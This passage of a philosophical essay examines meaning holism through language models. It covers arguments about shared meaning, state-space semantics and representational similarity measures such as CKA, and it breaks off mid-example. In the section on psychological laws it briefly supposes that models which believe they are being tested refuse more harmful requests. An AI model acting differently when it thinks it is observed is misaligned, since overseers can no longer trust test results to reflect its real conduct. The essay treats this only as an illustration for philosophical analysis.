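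The effect is larger for similar concepts, and often useful. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Because its pattern for gorillas is similar, it then predicts that gorillas like onions too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans don't like them, the new weight changes weaken its prediction about gorillas. For unrelated patterns, the many small changes mostly cancel out.

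Fine-tuning a model on the fact about cows and seaweed will therefore probably change what it infers about sheep too. In a network with a local code, training could in principle change only the connection between "cow" and "seaweed". A holist who accepts the total change thesis would say that every meaning had changed in both networks, and an atomist could say that none had changed in either. If only some differences in role matter to meaning, then the size of the side effects and which words they reach become important.

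## Communication, disagreement and psychological explanation if meanings are never shared

If the strongest form of holism is true, training a model on the fact about seaweed changes the meaning of every word it uses. Farmers could go on asking the model about cows and would notice no difference. Fodor and Lepore argue that the change would still matter, because much of what we say about people and their conversations presupposes shared meanings.

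The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the arguments, most of which come from Fodor and Lepore. They start from the premise that two people, or one person at two times, mean the same by a word only if they accept exactly the same inferences. Each argument then adds a premise about some ordinary activity. (A proposition is what a sentence says, which sentences in different languages can have in common.)

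| Activity | Added premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | A hearer understands a speaker only if they mean the same, and people who accept all the same inferences have nothing new to tell each other | Nobody can both understand a sentence and learn from it |
| Disagreement | People disagree only if one accepts a proposition that the other rejects | Nobody disagrees with anybody |
| Change of mind | To change one's mind is to reject a proposition one used to accept | Nobody changes her mind |
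| Drawing a new conclusion | An argument is valid only if its words keep their meanings throughout | Nobody can validly infer anything she didn't already accept |
| Learning a language | To understand a word, one has to grasp everything its meaning depends on | Nobody can learn a language word by word |
| Psychological laws | A law about a belief applies only to those who have that belief | No law about a particular belief covers two people |

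Michael Dummett's argument about learning requires only the claim that each word's meaning depends on the meanings of all the others. The other arguments threaten any view that identifies a word's meaning with its whole inferential role, but not Jackman's moderate holism.

### Telling someone something new

Companies run many copies of one language model at once, each in its own conversation. The copies have the same weights and therefore the same inferential roles, so even a strict holist should agree that they mean the same by every word, which hardly ever happens among people. Suppose one copy has a farm's accounts in its prompt and writes to another copy, "The farm lost money in March." The second copy can understand this and still get new information from it. Systems that accept all the same inferences can therefore inform each other when they have different information to apply those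 inferences to.

A critic could count each prompt as part of the system. The first copy would then accept the sentence about March and the second would not, so their meanings would differ. People always seem to be in this position, since what someone learns today affects what she will infer tomorrow. So the case of the copies shows that shared meaning is compatible with new information, but it doesn't show how people with different beliefs could share meanings.

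In 1992, Akeel Bilgrami proposed an account of how people with different beliefs can still mean the same thing by a word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes a word's aggregate content, which depends on all of a speaker's beliefs, from its local content, which depends only on the beliefs relevant to a particular conversation. If a waiter asks whether you want sugar in your coffee, the only relevant beliefs are that sugar is sweet and has a certain look and texture. You and the waiter probably share those beliefs, so you mean the same thing by "sugar" in that conversation, even if your other beliefs about it differ.

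The proposal has the opposite effect when applied to copies of one model. Suppose one copy is helping a café write its menu and another is helping a farmer choose a crop. Sweetness and texture are relevant in the first conversation, and rainfall and harvest dates in the second, so the copies have the same aggregate content for "sugar" but different local contents. Suppose the first copy tells the café's owner that brown sugar contains molasses, and she checks this with the second copy. If it answers "no", she will think the copies have contradicted each other, but on Bilgrami's view they may have been using "sugar" with different contents.

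Bilgrami could say that her question creates a new context in which the same beliefs are relevant to both answers. But then the content of the first copy's answer depends on who later compares it with what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes discuss a similar version of the view and point out that it fits badly with Bilgrami's claim that local contents are psychologically real.

Even among people, the proposal has trouble with new information. If the waiter tells you that the café's sugar comes from beets, he has a relevant belief that you lack, so the two of you seem to have different local contents. Bilgrami's solution leaves the point at issue out of the context and includes only what both sides accept. Local contents then explain less of what people do, because people in a dispute act on the disputed opinions. Shared mistakes cause a further problem. Suppose two people believe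 that all sugar comes from sugarcane, and someone asks them to name a product that comes from only one type of plant. Their belief is relevant, so it becomes part of what they mean by "sugar". That should make "sugar" a correct answer, but it is wrong because sugar also comes from beets.

According to Whiting in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, Brandom himself notes that his holism seems to threaten mutual understanding, because what a claim commits someone to depends on their other commitments. Wanderer says in *Communication* that Brandom avoids most of the usual solutions. On his account, people understand each other by keeping score of what each of them is committed and entitled to say, rather than by sharing a content.

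Suppose one model writes to another, "The meeting is on the first Monday in May." The second model has the information that this day is a public holiday in Britain. It can keep one list of what the first model would infer, such as that the staff will be at their desks that day, and another of what follows from the message together with its own beliefs, including that the meeting is on a holiday. With both lists, the second model can predict what the first will do and also use the message for its own purposes, even though the two models accept different inferences. But what a claim amounts to then depends on who keeps the lists, and *Brandom on Communication* interprets the view as a global form of relativism.

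Keeping score also requires matching the other speaker's words with one's own. Rapaport's *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* describes how a computer agent called Cassie could do this. Cassie's knowledge is a network of nodes. When another agent, Oscar, says that something is round, Cassie connects the word with its own node for "round", or makes a new node if the word is unfamiliar. Rapaport calls this translation. But an American agent that matches words by their spelling will misunderstand a British agent's report of a football match, and its score of the conversation will be wrong from then on. To explain why this is a mistake, a holist needs some relation between the two agents' words, even if it is weaker than sameness of meaning.

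### Disagreeing and changing one's mind

Suppose one model argues that *Tyrannosaurus* hunted in packs, and another company's model argues that it didn't. We would normally say one of them must be wrong. But the models differ in many of their inferences, so a strict holist would say they mean different things by "hunt" and "pack" and could both be right, like a Briton and an American who disagree about whether "football" players wear helmets.

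Using two copies of one model would guarantee shared meanings, but it would remove the difference of opinion. The developers could tell each copy to defend a different side, but the copies would still have the same dispositions and would contradict each other only because of their instructions.

Eric Lormand tried to make room for disagreement by giving each word many meanings. His *How to be a meaning holist* (1996) sets out to show that even extreme holism can make meanings more stable. *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content* (Margolis and Laurence 1998) explains the proposal with his example of two brothers. Each meaning is a "unit", roughly a separate test for using a word acceptably. Larry has three tests for "bird": whether something is a feathered flying animal, whether mommy calls it "a bird", and whether it is similar enough to certain things he takes to be birds. Moe, who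 may be blind, has only the test about mommy. Because the brothers share that unit, they can agree or disagree about whether Tweetie is something mommy calls "a bird". If one of Larry's units changes, he still has the others.

Margolis and Laurence reply that under holism the units are no more stable than the words. If Larry learns something about feathers, the meaning of "feather" changes, and so do the unit "feathered flying animal" and the word "bird". He believes that birds are animals, so "animal" changes, followed by "human" and "mommy". The unit he shared with Moe, about what mommy calls "a bird", therefore changes too. They add that sharing units does not amount to sharing a meaning. If Larry thinks that birds croak and that Susie is afraid of them, and Moe thinks both things about frogs, then Larry's "bird" may have more in common with Moe's "frog" than with Moe's "bird".

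Lormand could stop the chain by identifying units with strings of words, since a string stays the same when "feather" changes its meaning. But the Briton and the American also share the string "football", so sharing a string isn't enough for sharing a meaning. Lormand suggests that a few basic units could have meanings that don't depend on any others. That would provide some stability but, as Margolis and Laurence say, only because that part of the theory isn't holistic.

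The two-factor theory also gets its stability from reference, which isn't holistic. If both models use *Tyrannosaurus* to refer to the same animal, and likewise for their other words, then they contradict each other whatever else they infer. Fodor and Lepore ask what keeps the two factors together. Why couldn't a sentence have the inferential role of "4 is a prime number" and yet be true if and only if water is wet? Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, answers that reference itself depends partly on inferential role. A man who says "I have arthritis in my thigh" can still refer to arthritis if he thinks of it as a painful disease that mostly affects older people, but not if he thinks it is a bunch of bullets. This makes reference less independent of other beliefs than an atomist would like. Bilgrami also thinks that a speaker has to intend to use words as the community does. Hattiangadi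 and Schoubye deny that language models have the intentions meaning requires, so they would not accept that the two models disagree.

Other holists say that the inferences of a whole community fix the meanings of words, so both models would mean by "hunt" whatever English speakers mean. These holists have to decide whether the majority or the experts count. If the experts do, everyone's words would still change meaning daily, because experts learn something new every day. Another suggestion is to count only the inferences that people should make, which are the same for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if these include every inference that leads from truths to truths, the word "gold" could change its meaning when gold became more expensive than platinum.

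The same difficulty arises when someone disagrees with her past self. Block (1998), in *Holism*, imagines accepting the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejecting it. Rejecting the sentence changes its inferential role, so it no longer means what it meant when he accepted it, and it is hard to see how he could have reasoned about whether to give it up. An early checkpoint of a language model might likewise produce the sentence "*Tyrannosaurus* hunted in packs", and a later one, fine-tuned on recent research, might produce its negation. The developers would say that they had corrected an error, but a strict holist would have to say that the later checkpoint doesn't reject anything the earlier one accepted.

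Some holists, following Quine and Donald Davidson, question whether there is a clear difference between changing one's mind and changing the subject. Block reports a controversy over whether this makes meaning unsuitable for science. The lack of a clear difference would be awkward for the developers, who want to know whether the fine-tuning changed what the model accepts about *Tyrannosaurus* or how it uses the words "hunt in packs". They could ask the later checkpoint about wolves. If it denies that wolves hunt in packs, its use of the words has probably changed. If it gives the usual answers about wolves and lions, probably only its view of *Tyrannosaurus* has changed. Someone who agrees with Quine can accept this test but will think the difference is one of degree.

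David Lewis suggested a way to keep the distinction between disagreeing and meaning different things. As Block describes it, if three inferences are closely linked to the meaning of "if", we can require that a speaker make any two of them. Two models could then mean the same by "if" and disagree about one of the three. But choosing the three inferences requires separating inferences that determine meaning from those that don't, which is the kind of line Quine attacked. Requiring only two of the inferences also makes it more likely that several different meanings will meet the requirement.

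Holists can also accept that people never mean exactly the same thing and explain why they seem to. Pessin (1995) argues in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* that holism has the problems Fodor and Lepore describe in principle but avoids them in practice. Such a holist could say that two people never have exactly the same height either, and that we rightly ignore tiny differences. This would explain why it seems obvious that learning that the Seattle Zoo has four elephants doesn't change what one means by "elephant". But the comparison works only if meanings, like heights, can be close to one another, which is why many holists appeal to similarity of meaning.

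### Drawing new conclusions and learning new words

Feathers are light, and what is light is not dark, but it doesn't follow that feathers are not dark, because "light" changes its meaning between the premises. According to a strict holist, a similar change happens whenever someone infers a conclusion she didn't already accept, because accepting it changes what she means. She can then repeat the argument with the new meanings, and it will be valid, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that isn't the reasoning that led her to the conclusion.

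A language model that reasons in writing doesn't have this problem. Suppose it writes that every train on a certain line stops at Leeds and that the 9:15 is on that line, then concludes that the 9:15 stops at Leeds. Its weights don't change while it writes, so its inferential roles don't either, even if it has never produced that conclusion before.

Brandom's notion of belief supports a similar reply for people. If someone already believes, in a sense, everything her beliefs commit her to, a valid deduction adds nothing to her beliefs and changes no meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes mention this possibility, but add that an invalid inference would still change what she means, because it gives her new commitments.

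Dummett objects that people learn a language bit by bit, which seems impossible if understanding one word requires understanding all the others. Holism is plausible for some words. Block points out that students learn "force", "mass", "kinetic energy" and "momentum" together, by solving problems, because these words can't be defined in terms the students already understand. But a child doesn't seem to need any of these words to understand "broccoli".

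A holist can reply that the child has complete mastery of a small, changing language of her own, rather than a partial understanding of English. Something similar seems true of a language model in training. An early checkpoint may accept that cows are animals and not much else about them, and training can continue without anyone first checking whether the model has understood part of English. So a system can gradually acquire a whole network of inferential dispositions. But children also learn from what their parents tell them, and if the child's language has no meanings in common with her parents', the problem of communication returns. Rapaport holds the less drastic view that each belief means more as the network around it grows. If all we know about elephants is that they have trunks, and all we know about trunks is that elephants have them, we understand both words a little, and better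 as we learn more.

### Laws that cover more than one mind

We often use general statements about beliefs to explain what people do, for example that someone who believes she is in immediate danger releases adrenaline. If no two people ever have the same belief, such a statement can't apply to more than one of them. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, illustrate Fodor's version of this argument with two opera singers. You may think Robert J. Lurtsema's opinion is relevant to whether Callas was better than Tebaldi, while Fodor thinks it isn't. If every such difference makes your beliefs different, you and Fodor can't both believe that Callas was better.

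Jones and colleagues think that Fodor's holist is a straw man, and that only substantial differences in the surrounding beliefs change what someone believes. It may then be vague whether two people have the same belief, but science has many vague categories. The ancestors of today's echidnas resemble them less the further back one goes, and there is no particular point at which they stop being echidnas, but biologists can still make useful generalizations about echidnas. This is a good defense of psychology, but it gives up the total change thesis, so a holist who identifies meaning with the whole inferential role can't use it.

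Block defends the stricter holist by pointing out that a law can be about beliefs without mentioning any particular one. For example, if someone has a goal and believes that she can reach it only by a certain action, she will try to perform that action. This can be true of two people who never have the same goal. He thinks the statement about danger and adrenaline is too specific to be a law, much as "Large slippery rocks on mountaintops can damage cars on roads below" is too specific to be a law of physics.

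Researchers who study language models may want such specific statements. Suppose they find that models that believe someone is testing them refuse more harmful requests. Block's general law about goals and actions doesn't predict this unless one adds what the models want and believe. The researchers could leave out beliefs and say that models that answer "yes" to "Is this a test?" refuse more harmful requests. This claim is easy to check and doesn't require shared meanings. But they would probably expect the same of models that answer "yes" to "Is someone evaluating you?" or to the first question in French, because they would take all these answers to express the same belief, or nearly the same one.

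A strict holist has less difficulty with generalizations about a single checkpoint. Block admits that, on his view, a person's mental states are like the total state of a computer's memory, which hardly ever occurs twice. But a company can run thousands of exact copies of one checkpoint, so "Whenever this checkpoint believes that someone is testing it, it refuses more requests" could be true of very many conversations. The holist can't assume that the statement also applies to next month's checkpoint, because that checkpoint's belief would be a different one.

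### Which activities need identical meanings

Valid deduction needs identical meanings, because what follows about one thing may not follow about something slightly different. But the meanings have to stay the same only within one system and only until the deduction is finished, and a model with fixed weights meets that condition. Disagreement and change of mind need identical truth conditions, because if two sentences are true under even slightly different conditions, one model can accept the first and another reject the second without either being wrong. Identical truth conditions are also enough, so two models can disagree about whether *Tyrannosaurus* hunted in packs even if only one of them infers that it had feathers.

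Communication often doesn't require identical meanings. A stranger can successfully direct you to the station even if you and he would infer somewhat different things from "station". A child's meanings only have to be close enough to her parents' for conversation to work, and they can get closer over time. A generalization about models that believe they are in a test needs only a category that many models belong to, and its boundary can be vague, as the boundary of a species can. In each case, a holist who relies on similar meanings has to explain what makes two inferential roles similar. Block, who favors this approach, conceded in 1998 that nobody had made a specific proposal about the dimensions along which meanings can be similar.

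## Similar meaning in place of identical meaning

Many holists say that people mean only similar things by the same words, and that this is enough. Harman (1973) and Block (1986) took this view, and Paul Churchland has defended a version based on neural networks. On this view, a model that learns the fact about seaweed no longer means exactly the same thing by "cow", but the change is so small that farmers can ignore it. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, think that similar meanings couldn't take the place of identical ones, and that nobody has explained what makes two meanings similar.

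### Concepts as positions in a space

Churchland's theory, state-space semantics, treats a concept as a position in a space. In one of his examples, the space represents faces. Each dimension stands for a property that affects how alike two faces look, such as nose width, and a face's position shows how much of each property it has. Churchland drew this space with three dimensions, though he thought people probably use at least twenty. If the dimensions are the right ones, people judge faces that are close together in the space to look alike.

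Other concepts can have positions too. In a space with dimensions for size, tameness and so on, "cow" might be close to "sheep" and far from "bicycle". Fodor and Lepore point out that this resembles an older theory, on which a concept is a bundle of features and two concepts are similar if they share many of them. The main difference is that features are either present or absent, while positions on a dimension vary by degree. In both theories, which concepts count as similar depends on which properties we choose. For example, if we replace the width of the nose with the person's weight, distances in the space no longer predict which faces look alike.

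### Four things that meanings are for

Fodor and Lepore first argue that similarity of meaning would be of little use even if we could measure it. A theory of meaning should imply, for example, that "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. They guess that a theory based on similarity would link "is dead" to a range of properties similar to being dead, such as being in a coma on one's deathbed. But a man in a coma isn't dead. Nor does the similarity of his condition to death make the sentence roughly true, just as "Dogs are cats" is simply false even though dogs have a lot in common with cats.

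A holist can reject this guess by saying that "is dead" has one exact meaning in each speaker's language, and that similarity holds between one speaker's meaning and another's. In the same way, a woman can be exactly 170 centimetres tall and also about as tall as her sister. Block can also say that reference determines when a sentence is true, and that only inferential role, the other factor in meaning, is a matter of similarity. Fodor and Lepore admit in a footnote that the proposals they know of either keep the ordinary notion of what a word applies to or don't discuss it.

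Fodor and Lepore's next argument is about phrases. If the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts, "brown" should mean the same in "brown dog" as in "brown cat". They express this as the principle that anything that is part of a word's meaning is also part of the meaning of any phrase containing the word. They think the principle becomes false if we replace "is part of" with "is similar to part of". Cats and leopards are both felines, so what "the leopard is on the mat" means includes something similar to the meaning of "cat". Leopards and explosions are both dangerous, so the leopard sentence also has something in common with "the explosion caused a lot of damage". But nothing in the meaning of the explosion sentence is similar to the meaning of "cat".

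This shows that similarity isn't transitive, but it isn't a counterexample to the revised principle, because the sentence about the leopard isn't part of the sentence about the explosion. In fact, the revised principle follows from the original one. If "dog" keeps its exact meaning in "brown dog", anything similar to part of the meaning of "dog" is also similar to part of the meaning of "brown dog". There would be a problem only if a word's meaning shifted slightly whenever it became part of a longer phrase. Suppose each step turned the vector for "dog" by 10 degrees. The vectors before and after any single step would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after nine steps in the same direction the vector would be at right angles to the original, and the similarity would be 0. Someone who says that different speakers mean similar things isn't committed to any such shift within one speaker's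 language. (Whether inferential roles combine in the right way at all is a separate question.)

Translation seems a better case for similarity, since good translations are rarely perfect. Fodor and Lepore rightly reply that a finite theory can translate infinitely many sentences only by matching words and adding rules for combining them, and that sentences built from similar words need not be similar in meaning. The French word "fleuve" is similar in meaning to "river", but it applies only to rivers that flow into the sea. The Marne flows into the Seine, so "La Marne n'est pas un fleuve" is true, while "The Marne is not a river" is false. A good translator would add a few words to avoid the mistake. To do that, she has to know how the two words differ, which she can't learn from a number measuring their similarity.

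The last argument is about explaining what people do. If someone wants a diamond and believes she will get one only if she goes to a certain shop, she will normally try to go there. This "practical syllogism" works only if the desire and the belief are both about diamonds. Imitation diamonds are very similar to real ones, but if she believes that the shop sells only imitations, her desire for a diamond gives her no reason to go. Fodor and Lepore add that a landscape with a hungry tiger can look much like one without, and that telling such things apart is a large part of what thinking is for. Similar things are always similar in some particular respect, and which respect it is can matter a great deal.

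A holist can say that one woman's desire and belief are about exactly the same thing, but has difficulty when an explanation has to cover many people. Suppose a jeweller predicts that people who want a diamond, and who think that only her shop sells them, will come to her shop. The prediction will probably still be correct if some customers disagree about how diamonds form. But customers who also count imitations as diamonds may be satisfied with a present from the market. Both groups might have concepts that are 95% similar to the jeweller's, but she needs to know whether the remaining 5% affects what they will buy.

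### Counting shared beliefs

An obvious way to measure similarity of meaning is to count the beliefs or inferences that two people share, but this presupposes the identity of meaning that similarity was supposed to replace. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a husband and wife mean similar things by "cat" because they both believe that cats make good pets, that cats are mammals and so on. But they share these beliefs only if they mean the same thing by "pet" and "mammal", and a strict holist denies that they do.

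The holist could count beliefs that are merely similar. The similarity between the couple's meanings of "cat" would then depend on the similarity between their meanings of "pet", and vice versa. Suppose, to simplify, that the two similarities must be equal and that nothing else affects them. Then both could be 0.9, 0.2 or 0. Meanings can still be similar despite this circularity, but the degree of similarity is left open unless something outside the circle determines it for at least some words.

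Reference could do this. If the couple's words "pet" and "mammal" refer to the same animals, their beliefs about cats are true under the same conditions, and a two-factor theorist can count those beliefs as shared. Similarity of inferential role then depends on identity of reference. Block can accept this dependence, but a holist who hoped to explain communication by inferential roles alone can't.

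Even with a legitimate way to count shared beliefs, some of the counts will be low. Someone who has never been to Omaha may share very few beliefs about it with someone who grew up there, although the two can easily talk about it. It helps to count only the beliefs that are relevant to a particular conversation, as Bilgrami suggests. If the person who has never been there only wants to know whether Omaha has an airport, their different beliefs about its schools don't matter.

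### Spaces with different dimensions

Churchland measures distances instead of counting beliefs, but we can measure the distance between two people's concepts only if both concepts have positions in the same space. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people whose concepts of Nebraska differ in one way. One thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for closeness to Guadalajara, so we can't measure the distance between their concepts.

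Another of their examples is the concept of a rock. Suppose Ruth has dimensions only for hardness, colour and weight, and her concept is at (0.9, 0.5, 0.8). Sam agrees with her on all three, but he also has dimensions for how alive and how abstract things are. He thinks rocks are livelier than turtles and about as abstract as numbers, so his concept is at (0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9). (The numbers are invented.) If we ignore the extra dimensions, the distance between the two concepts is 0, although Sam's beliefs about rocks are very strange. If we give Ruth a 0 on each extra dimension, the distance is about 1.27, but then we treat her as believing rocks are lifeless and concrete, when she has no view on either. Neither choice follows from the formula for distance.

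People can also share the same dimensions but weight them differently. One person may think being well read is important for philosophers but not for engineers, and another may think the opposite. The theory also has to explain why a dimension stands for a particular property. If "apple" gets its meaning partly from its position on a dimension for redness, it would be circular for that dimension to get its meaning from apples. Churchland came to rely on causal relations between representations and the world. Fodor and Lepore then ask why "dog" couldn't get its meaning from a causal relation to dogs, which would make the space unnecessary. A defender of the space can reply that different words may get their meanings in different ways, but that means accepting that some meanings don't depend on position.

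Fodor and Lepore object to comparing thoughts by comparing neural activity, which we can record without knowing what the neurons represent. They argue that this confuses two kinds of space. In a semantic space, each dimension stands for a property such as hardness. In a neural space, each dimension is the level of activity of one neuron. Even if every kind of thought is a kind of brain state, it follows only that people in the same kind of brain state have the same thought, not that people in similar brain states have similar thoughts. In an artificial network, for example, two almost identical activations can lead to opposite answers if one is just above a threshold and the other just below it.

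### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

Fodor and Lepore argued in their 1992 book on holism that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are the same, and that it is as hard to say when two dimensions are the same as when two meanings are. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answer that we can compare two networks without matching their dimensions. We can give both networks the same inputs, measure the distances between each network's representations of them, and compare the two sets of distances.

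Suppose that two networks, one with two units and one with three, respond to three colour samples as follows:

| Sample | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Yellow | (3, 0) | (1, 4, 1) |
| Blue | (0, 4) | (1, 1, 5) |

We can't subtract (0, 0) from (1, 1, 1), but we can calculate the distance between any two points within the same network by squaring the differences between their coordinates, adding the squares and taking the square root. In both networks, red is 3 from yellow and 4 from blue. Yellow is also 5 from blue in both, since √(3² + 4²) = 5 in network A and √(0² + 3² + 4²) = 5 in network B. The three colours therefore form a triangle of the same size and shape in each network.

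Real networks seldom match this exactly, so Laakso and Cottrell calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. It is 1 here, and it would be close to 0 if the two lists were unrelated. Moving, rotating or reflecting all of a network's points together doesn't change the correlation, and neither does doubling every distance. Adding the same amount to every distance doesn't change it either, even though this changes the shape. For example, the distances 3, 4 and 5 have a correlation of 1 with 13, 14 and 15, but the first three form a right triangle and the second three form a nearly equilateral one.

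The method requires us to know which sample produced each point in each network. Suppose network B had responded to yellow with (1, 1, 5) and to blue with (1, 4, 1). The triangle would be the same, but red would now be 4 from yellow and 3 from blue, and the correlation with network A would fall to 0.5. Laakso and Cottrell therefore assume that each point is labeled with the stimulus that produced it. This leaves open whether one could match the points from their relations alone.

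We can also use the method on Ruth and Sam. Suppose they share two dimensions, on which both place rocks at (0, 0), turtles at (3, 0) and pillows at (0, 4), and Sam has a third dimension for how alive things are. If he gives rocks a 4 on it and gives turtles and pillows a 0, his distances are 5 between rocks and turtles, about 5.7 between rocks and pillows, and 5 between turtles and pillows. Their correlation with Ruth's 3, 4 and 5 is 0. If he gave all three the same score, the extra dimension would make no difference and the correlation would be 1. So Fodor and Lepore were wrong to say that similarity is undefined for spaces with different dimensions. But the calculation uses labels for rocks, turtles and pillows, and its result depends on which things we compare.

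### The colour experiment

Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on small networks that learned to classify colours. Their data were 627 patterns, each recording how much light of various wavelengths a colour sample reflected. The networks had to classify each pattern as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Laakso and Cottrell thought of the networks as belonging to different species with different sense organs, so they encoded the patterns in four ways:

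- The "real" encoding used 12 numbers between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding turned each of these into eight zeros and ones, which made 96 in total.
- The "gaussian" encoding represented each number by the activity of five units, with the most activity in the units closest to its value.
- The "sequential" encoding gave only the pattern's place in the list, from 1 to 627, as three digits.

The patterns were listed in order of colour, with all the reds first, so a pattern's number in the sequential encoding was a good clue to its colour.

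For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks, each with three units in its middle layer, from different random starting weights. They then showed each network all the patterns and calculated the distances between the resulting activations in that layer, which gave 196,251 distances per network. The correlations between these sets of distances were all above 0.87 for networks with the same encoding. For networks with different encodings, they were above 0.8, except when one of the encodings was the sequential one, where they were somewhat lower.

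The result across encodings is less surprising than it sounds, because some of the encodings were already alike. Laakso and Cottrell found that distances between patterns in the real and gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training. The binary encoding's correlation with each of these was only about 0.6, so training did make the networks that used it more like the others.

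In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of units in the middle layer from 1 to 10, using the sequential encoding and a version of the real encoding with 61 numbers. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.93 within each encoding. The networks weren't simply copying their input, since the correlation between the middle layer and the input was only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one. But the correlation between networks with different encodings was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. This experiment is good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrange colours in the same way, but much weaker evidence that networks with different encodings do.

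### From similar arrangements to similar contents

Laakso and Cottrell concluded that they had found just the kind of criterion for similarity of content that Fodor and Lepore had asked for. Churchland agreed, but Fodor and Lepore replied that the method only compares neural spaces. In their view, it explains how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, which is no more a question about meaning than how jets and diesels can both be engines.

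Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, defends a theory close to Churchland's but retells a story that supports their point. Researchers trained a network to recognise photographs of camouflaged tanks. It did well on the original photographs but failed completely on new ones. All the original photographs of tanks had been taken in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to tell them apart by the light. A second network that really detected tanks might have arranged the original photographs in the same way. The correlation between the two arrangements would then have been close to 1, although one network represented tanks and the other represented morning light. New photographs would reveal the difference only if they included tanks in the afternoon. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can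 lead to wrong conclusions about how two systems work.

Shea thinks the method can nevertheless show that two networks represent the same things, if they learned from the same samples and their activations form clusters. On his theory, clusters of nearby points carry content, rather than single units. A cluster represents whatever property the samples that produce it share, as long as that property is distinctive of them and matters for the task. If all the red samples produce activations in one region, that region represents red, however many units the network has. This is his answer to Fodor and Lepore's worry about networks of different sizes.

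But for Shea, two networks can have the same content without a high correlation. One network might put its cluster for yellow between red and blue, and another might put blue in the middle. Their correlation could be low, but both would have a cluster for each colour. The philosopher Calvo Garzón used such cases to object to Laakso and Cottrell. Shea can accept these cases because he uses distances only to find the clusters, not to determine what they mean. An inferential role theorist can't give the same answer, because on Shea's theory a cluster gets its content from samples in the world, not from its relations to other clusters.

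The colour task may also have been a favourable case. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, applied an extended version of the method to many more networks. Those that classified colours developed similar arrangements, which also matched human judgements of how alike colours are. Networks that classified faces, Churchland's own example, could learn the same task with different arrangements, and these didn't always reflect which faces people find similar.

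Comparing distances has nonetheless become common practice. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it for neuroscientists who could not match a model's units to brain recordings, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* complains that there are now far too many competing measures. Such a measure can show that two systems distinguish the same things, but concluding that they therefore mean the same requires a theory of content. Churchland's theory says that content depends on both a point's position among other points and its causal relations to the world. The labels capture some of these causal relations, since they record which stimulus caused which activation. *A critique of the similarity space theory of concepts* (2007) raises a more basic doubt about the role of position, arguing that regions of a space can't be components of judgments and so can't be concepts.

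### Later accounts of similar concepts

Other philosophers have tried to define similarity for concepts themselves. Schroeder's *A recipe for concept similarity* presents a measure called Proportion. He argues that two people whose concepts differ in content can still understand each other, agree and disagree if their concepts have a high enough Proportion score. Dresner responds to the complaint that holists rarely say exactly what they mean by similarity. His *Holism, Meaning Similarity and Inferential Space* (2019) gives an algebraic theory of how similar inferences are, modelled on measurement theory, which studies what justifies representing properties such as length with numbers. Dresner's theory is closer to inferential role semantics than a comparison of activations is.

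Pollock argues in *Mental content, holism and communication* that relying on similarity is not a defect of holism. In her view, communication succeeds to the degree that speaker and hearer have similar contents in mind, and this explains success and failure better than shared content does. The earlier example of the man who says he has arthritis in his thigh shows why. If his community determines what "arthritis" means, he and his doctor share a content, though he doesn't fully understand what he is saying. Shared content then can't easily explain what went wrong between them, whereas Pollock can say that their contents were only partly similar.

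She still needs to avoid a circle in which the similarity of each concept depends on the similarity of others. She suggests starting by comparing the perceptual representations connected with people's concepts. This works better for "red" than for "mortgage", though "mortgage" might be indirectly connected to perception. It does not help with a language model that has processed only text, or with comparing such a model to a person.

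A similarity threshold also has an odd result when each checkpoint of a model differs only slightly from the one before. Each checkpoint will count as understanding its neighbours, but the first and last may be too different to understand each other. That seems acceptable for understanding, since the same is true of English speakers a thousand years apart. But disagreement requires identical truth conditions, so a model that says the Marne is not a "fleuve" doesn't disagree with one that says it is a "river", however similar the two words are.

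## Whether separately trained networks come to represent things alike

The networks in Laakso and Cottrell's colour experiment were tiny, and all learned from the same colour samples. A large language model has thousands of dimensions, and different companies train their models on different collections of text. If such models still arranged things in the same way, a holist could reasonably hope that they mean similar things by their words. Several groups have found some resemblance, but they disagree about what it consists in.

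### Two measures of similarity

Most of this research uses one of two measures. Both, like the correlation of distances, start from the vectors that two networks produce for the same inputs.

The first measure is mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, one lists the k other inputs whose vectors are closest to its own in the first network, does the same for the second network, and calculates the share of the k inputs that are on both lists. The score is the average of these shares, so it is 1 if the lists always match.

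The second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes three steps:

1. Subtract each network's average vector from all its vectors, so that every position is relative to the centre.
2. For each network, make a table of the dot products of every input with every input, including itself.
3. Read each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine similarity of the two lists.

If K and L are the two tables, the score is

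ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√ΣKᵢⱼ² × √ΣLᵢⱼ²).

When each network has only one number for each input, this works out to the square of the correlation between the two lists of numbers. Here are three invented networks of that kind:

| Word | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sheep | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| goat | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| pig | 4 | 4 | 101 |
| car | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| bus | 101 | 103 | 4 |
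| train | 103 | 101 | 103 |
| tram | 104 | 104 | 104 |

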